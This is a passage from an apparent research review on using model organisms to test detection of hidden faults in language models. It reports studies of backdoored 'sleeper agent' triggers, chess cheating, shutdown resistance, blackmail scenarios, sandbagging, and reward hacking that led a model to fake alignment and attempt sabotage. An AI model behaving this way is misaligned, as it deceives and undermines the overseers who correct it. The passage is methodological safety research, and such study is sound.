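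Mixing in unrelated data had no reliable effect. Across eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the findings of Minder and colleagues, who did not hold the strength of the behaviour constant. That may explain part of the disagreement, but they also used different models and different ways of reading the activity.

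Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 organisms by *distillation*, training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. The teachers were organisms or models with the quirk written into their prompts, and each student had a different architecture from its teacher. When the teacher was an organism, oracles identified the student's quirk 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for organisms trained directly. For students of DPO teachers, the figure was 5.6%. One possible explanation is that the original training data are written in an unnatural style that makes the quirk easier to find, whereas the quirk appears in a student's training data only among its teacher's normal answers. Oracles identified the quirk much more often in students of prompted models than in other students, but many of these students also showed their quirks more often on unrelated prompts.

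These results don't establish how well any of the four methods would work on a commercial model. The organisms had only about a billion weights, and a preference for Italian food may leave different traces in a model than a plan to deceive would. The experiment does show that a method's success on one organism is weak evidence that it will work on another, even one with the same behaviour. If a finding doesn't hold when the training method changes, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a much larger model with a different fault.

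### Damage from installing a behaviour

A training method can also change an organism in ways unrelated to its fault. *How to train your model organism*, by Wang, Bau and Wallace, proposes three checks. The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation. Neither its written reasoning nor its internal activity should contain obvious signs of the fine-tuning.

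To measure how natural the reasoning is, a language model sees solutions to school mathematics problems and has to say whether each came from the organism or the original model. If d is the share it gets right, then:

naturalness = min(2(1 − d), 1)

The organism gets the full score of 1 if the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 if the judge is always right.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 organisms that another group had released. Each followed a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. On average, they kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation but scored only 46.7% for natural reasoning, so the judge could identify their work roughly 77% of the time. Their makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reasons even when asked. A study that used such organisms could underestimate how much an auditor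 would learn by asking a commercial model to explain itself. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of what they had lost.

Wang and colleagues also tested 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Those with better general knowledge had quirks that were easier to find with the logit lens, with a correlation of 0.76. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.92. The correlation also held only when they applied the lens to the organism alone. With a reference model it was 0.16, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative.

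The training method probably explains most of the correlation between knowledge and readability. Organisms trained with DPO tended to have both better general knowledge and more readable quirks than those trained to copy text. Knowledge could therefore predict readability without affecting it. Similarly, the label "agent" might predict misbehaviour only because it indicates how developers trained a system.

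The 80 organisms with hidden rules show more clearly how such correlations can mislead. Auditors again did better on the more capable organisms. But so did an auditor that saw only ten of an organism's yes-or-no answers and never interacted with it, so the organism's general knowledge could not have helped. The correlation arose because simpler rules are easier to guess and do less damage to an organism's abilities when installed. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for the simplicity of the rules, the correlation disappeared. They also compared each organism before and after retraining, which holds the rule constant. The logit lens still improved most on the organisms whose abilities had recovered most.

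To make organisms with less damage, they suggest moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned

Each weight is set a fraction q of the way from its original value to its fine-tuned value, so q = 0 gives the original model and q = 1 the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 2 before fine-tuning and 3 afterwards, q = 0.8 sets it to 2.8. The researchers tried this on a model they had trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. Its medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered as q fell, and down to q = 0.8 it still chose the biased answer as often as before. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for the model to be a useful organism.

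This method makes an organism more like the original model, but the organism is meant to resemble a model that has acquired a serious fault, perhaps over months of training. Such a fault might cause damage or leave traces of its own, and in that case an organism that looked undamaged would be a worse guide than one with some damage. The proposed checks are good at identifying side effects of hurried fine-tuning, such as losing the ability to hold a conversation, but they can't show that an organism without those side effects resembles a model whose fault arose naturally.

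Making a model organism more natural also has varying effects on detection. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models, each with one of three medical biases. The Jacobian lens revealed more about a bias involving race in models with better medical accuracy, but less about a bias involving gender in models that were better at conversation. Mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, so they advise against it unless there is another reason for it. Minder and colleagues instead recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible. Both recommendations could be right for different tests, because traces in the internal activity would spoil a test of a method that reads that activity, while unnatural reasoning would spoil a test of a monitor that reads what the model writes.

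### From a possible behaviour to a likely one

Model organisms provide their best evidence for claims that something can happen. For example, the *Sleeper Agents* models are enough to refute the claim that safety training always removes hidden triggers, whether or not those models were typical. Concluding that a particular commercial model could keep a trigger in the same way requires some evidence that it is similar to them, but much less than a claim about how often this happens would require.

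Researchers install a model organism's faulty behaviour on purpose, so its presence isn't evidence of how common that behaviour is in other models. In some experiments, researchers instead put an ordinary model in a situation that might provoke the behaviour. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that many of these experiments don't support conclusions about how common it is either.

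They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without calculating how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

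Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a system's *capability* to do something from its *propensity*, or tendency, to do it without instructions. They describe an experiment in which a model gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers told it to. The researchers concluded that evaluators should worry about models hiding their abilities, but the result could equally show that models follow instructions. In another study, models had the chance to cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating, but the study's definition also included unexpected moves, some of which may just have been bad ones.

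They also suggest a useful control for experiments on shutdown. Researchers often tell a model to finish a task at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes carries on. They could also give the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the shutdown result would be evidence of confusion about instructions rather than a wish to survive. When a model blackmails an employee in a story that leaves it no other way to reach its goal, the result shows that it can blackmail someone, but not how often it would in an ordinary office.

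One reply is that some of this work was never meant to measure frequency. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote a study of insider trading by a language model that presents its single example as an existence proof. If a behaviour could be catastrophic, one example may justify further work. An artificial scenario can also be informative about real ones that share its important features, as a crash test is even though people don't normally drive into concrete blocks. But readers of these experiments often treat them as evidence of how common a behaviour is, which is like using a crash test to estimate the number of accidents.

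A better reply is to look for misalignment that researchers did not deliberately create. In the AISI runs described earlier, an agent tried to deceive a real person without being asked to. By 2026, the institute where Summerfield and colleagues work had therefore published a case that didn't depend on an invented story. But those runs were hacking exercises, so they aren't a fair sample of how people use agents.

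In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, whose experiment is closer to how a fault might arise in development. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its commercial models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, none of which the training had directly rewarded. The experiment was still partly artificial, because the researchers supplied the information and chose the tasks. But they did not write examples of sabotage for the model to copy, so the result is much better evidence that ordinary training could have such effects than a deliberately installed fault would be.

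The study also offers a rare chance to see whether a finding from a model organism carries over. In earlier work, a model trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the code was requested for a security class. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but, similarly, did not become broadly misaligned. A similar change in framing prevented broad misalignment despite a different training method and different tasks, which makes it more likely that the finding reflects something general about how models learn from bad behaviour.

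Other findings would not have carried over even within this one model. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. An investigator who ran only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had fixed the misalignment.

A detection method's usefulness also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a method flags 90% of faulty models and 5% of healthy ones. Among 500 faulty organisms and 500 healthy controls, it would flag 450 organisms and 25 controls, so 95% of its warnings would be correct. If only 10 of 1,000 commercial models had the fault, it would flag 9 of them and about 50 healthy ones, so only 15% of its warnings would be correct. If natural faults were also 2.5 times as hard to find as installed ones, the ratio between the trained and distilled organisms in *The Model Organism Lottery*,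 the share of correct warnings would fall to about 7%.

Researchers could test whether a detection method is reliable by adjusting it on organisms made with six of the seven training methods, measuring its accuracy on the seventh, and repeating this with each training method left out in turn. They could then try it on models like the one in which cheating on programming tasks led to sabotage, without telling the people running the test which models were faulty. Consistently high accuracy across all these tests would be a reason to use the detection method on a commercial model. A high average would not be a reason if accuracy varied widely between training methods, because nobody knows which organisms the commercial model most resembles.
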